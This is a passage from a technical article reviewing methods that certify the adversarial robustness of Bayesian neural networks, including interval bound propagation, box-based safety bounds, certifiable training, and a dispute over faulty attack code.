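A stricter definition of "acceptable" connects the two properties. If every acceptable output gives the true class a probability above $a$, the average probability of that class is at least $a\,P_{\text{safe}}$ everywhere in $T$. For example, suppose that in 90% of the networks, the true class's logit always exceeds each of the nine others by at least 4. Those networks give the true class a probability of at least 0.86, so the average is at least 0.77 and the BNN's answer is safe.

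### Proving safety with boxes of weights

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, compute a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ for a mean-field Gaussian posterior:

1. Draw a network from the posterior.
2. Build a box around its weights by letting each weight vary a little in both directions. The width depends on the weight's variance and a chosen margin.
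3. Calculate limits on the output that hold for every image in $T$ and every weight setting in the box.
4. If all outputs within these limits are acceptable, keep the box.
5. Repeat many times and merge boxes that overlap.
6. Add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes.

Every network inside a box that passes step 4 is safe, so the total can't exceed $P_{\text{safe}}$. It may be much smaller, because the boxes don't cover all the safe networks.

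Step 3 can use interval bound propagation (IBP), which needs only simple arithmetic. If one pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight between 1.0 and 1.2, their product lies between 0.40 and 0.72. If a second pixel lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and its weight between −0.5 and −0.3, that product lies between −0.15 and −0.03. The unit's input is therefore between 0.25 and 0.69, and IBP passes this interval to the next layer. IBP gives loose bounds because it treats the inputs to a layer as independent, so one unit can use a pixel's lowest value while another uses the same pixel's highest. Linear bound propagation (LBP) accounts for some of the dependence between inputs by using sloping lines as limits, which gives tighter bounds but takes about five times as long.

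For step 6, write $m_j$ and $\sigma_j$ for the mean and standard deviation of weight $j$, and $l_j$ and $u_j$ for the limits of the box. Since the weights are independent, the probability of one box is

$$\prod_j\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_j-m_j}{\sigma_j}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{l_j-m_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right]$$

This product severely limits the method. A network for MNIST with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 269,000 weights. A single box that holds 90% of the posterior has to extend about five standard deviations to either side of nearly every weight's mean. A box that extends only two would hold almost none of the posterior. The proof in step 3 then has to cover every network in the box, which is feasible only if the standard deviations are very small. The method should therefore work best on posteriors so narrow that the BNN is almost an ordinary network.

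### Results on aircraft and digits

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a collision-avoidance task. A BNN with one hidden layer of 512 units receives four measurements of two aircraft's positions and movements and picks one of nine instructions for the pilot. Two of the properties they checked required the BNN to give a particular instruction, such as a descent, throughout a region where it was right. Using IBP, they proved that at least 97% of sampled networks complied. The other two required the BNN never to give a particular instruction in a region where it was wrong, and they proved that 99.99% complied. The calculations took between 26 and 136 seconds.

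On MNIST, they required only that the networks' answer not change. For the BNN with two layers of 256 units, they certified $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images. With 512 units per layer, the average bound was fairly tight, within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks.

The perturbations were tiny, however. For networks with one hidden layer, $\varepsilon$ was 0.025, a twelfth of the standard size for MNIST, and for those with two it was 0.001. Ordinary image files can't store a change of 0.001, because their 256 brightness levels are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The results also concern individual networks, so even a $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.9 doesn't strictly guarantee the average prediction without a minimum lead for the correct class.

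*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) had earlier estimated a similar probability by sampling. It draws networks from the posterior, checks each with existing tools for ordinary networks, and reports the share that pass, with a margin of error. Wicker and colleagues correctly point out that such estimates can't give certified guarantees, but the remaining risk can be very small. By a standard bound, 738 networks are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 4,300 reduce the chance of missing that margin to one in a billion. Checking each network is harder, because exact verification soon becomes impractical as networks grow.

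*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) continues the work on tighter bounds. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) presents lower bounds provably tighter than those from earlier sampling-based methods.

### Training a network that is easier to certify

Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, combined training with certification and aimed at the average prediction itself. They replace the usual likelihood of each training label with

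$$\lambda\,p(y\mid x,w)+(1-\lambda)\min_{\|\tilde x-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}p(y\mid\tilde x,w)$$

with $\lambda=0.25$, so the worst case counts for three quarters. Nobody can calculate the minimum exactly for a network of useful size, so they use the lower limit that IBP gives. PGD could estimate the minimum too, but it may miss the worst image and so make the network look safer than it is. Because the IBP limit is differentiable, the method works with HMC as well as with VI and SWAG.

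They describe this likelihood as a well-defined probability, but its values for the different labels don't generally add up to 1. If a network's probability for "7" ranges from 0.4 to 0.9 over the nearby pictures, and "1" gets the rest, the minimums are 0.4 for "7" and 0.1 for "1", which add up to only 0.5. It's safer to regard the method as generalised Bayesian inference. Feng and colleagues object to it for the same reason they object to Adv-BNN.

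After training, IBP runs on each of the $N$ sampled networks whose predictions the BNN averages. For each network, it finds a lower limit on the probability of the true class and an upper limit on the probability of each other class. If the average lower limit exceeds every average upper limit, no alteration within $\varepsilon$ can change the BNN's answer. This guarantee holds for a fixed set of sampled networks, but becomes statistical if the user draws new ones for every prediction.

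The certificate is calculated as if each network received the image that is worst for it, although all the networks receive the same image. In the two-network example, the average prediction is safe up to a distance of 0.78, but this method would certify the BNN only up to 0.6, even with perfect limits for each network. The certificate therefore doesn't account for differences in which alterations harm each network, and those differences were the main reason to expect a BNN to be robust.

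For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Wicker, Chen and colleagues used BNNs with one hidden layer of 512 units and set $\varepsilon=0.1$. For CIFAR-10 they used a small convolutional network and set $\varepsilon=1/255$, an eighth of the usual value.

- With standard training, they could certify none of the MNIST images, whichever way they approximated the posterior.
- Training on PGD images raised accuracy under PGD to around 80% on MNIST, but they still could not certify a single image.
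- Training with IBP gave similar accuracy under PGD, and certificates for up to 75% of the images on MNIST, 73% on Fashion-MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 60% of clean images correctly, so the certificate covered most of the images they got right. Certifying 0% of images doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable, since IBP's bounds may be too loose for networks trained without it.

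Wicker, Chen and colleagues say their CIFAR-10 result is comparable to the best for ordinary networks. They got their 75% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10 with SWAG, the method closest to ordinary training. The experiments show that a defender can train a certifiable BNN, but give little reason to think the random weights helped.

Training with IBP also made the MNIST BNNs more uncertain about pictures of clothing, while they stayed confident about digits. On CIFAR-10, BNNs with standard training were more confident about photographs of house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images. Training with IBP reversed this for every method except SWAG.

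### The disputed 40% and the certificates

According to Feng and colleagues, faulty attack code in this study gave HMC a robust accuracy of 40% on Fashion-MNIST instead of about 6%. They don't report a new attack on that study's network, so the 6% may be an estimate based on the similar result for their own HMC network, which had a different design.

The criticism applies to accuracy under PGD but not to the certificates, because IBP uses neither an attack nor its gradients. If IBP certifies 73% of the images for a network, no attack within the same $\varepsilon$ can reduce that network's accuracy to 6%, unless the proof or its implementation is wrong. The 40% figure is therefore presumably for an HMC network with standard training. However, Wicker and colleagues' claim that BNNs with better posterior approximations resisted PGD better does depend on the faulty attack.
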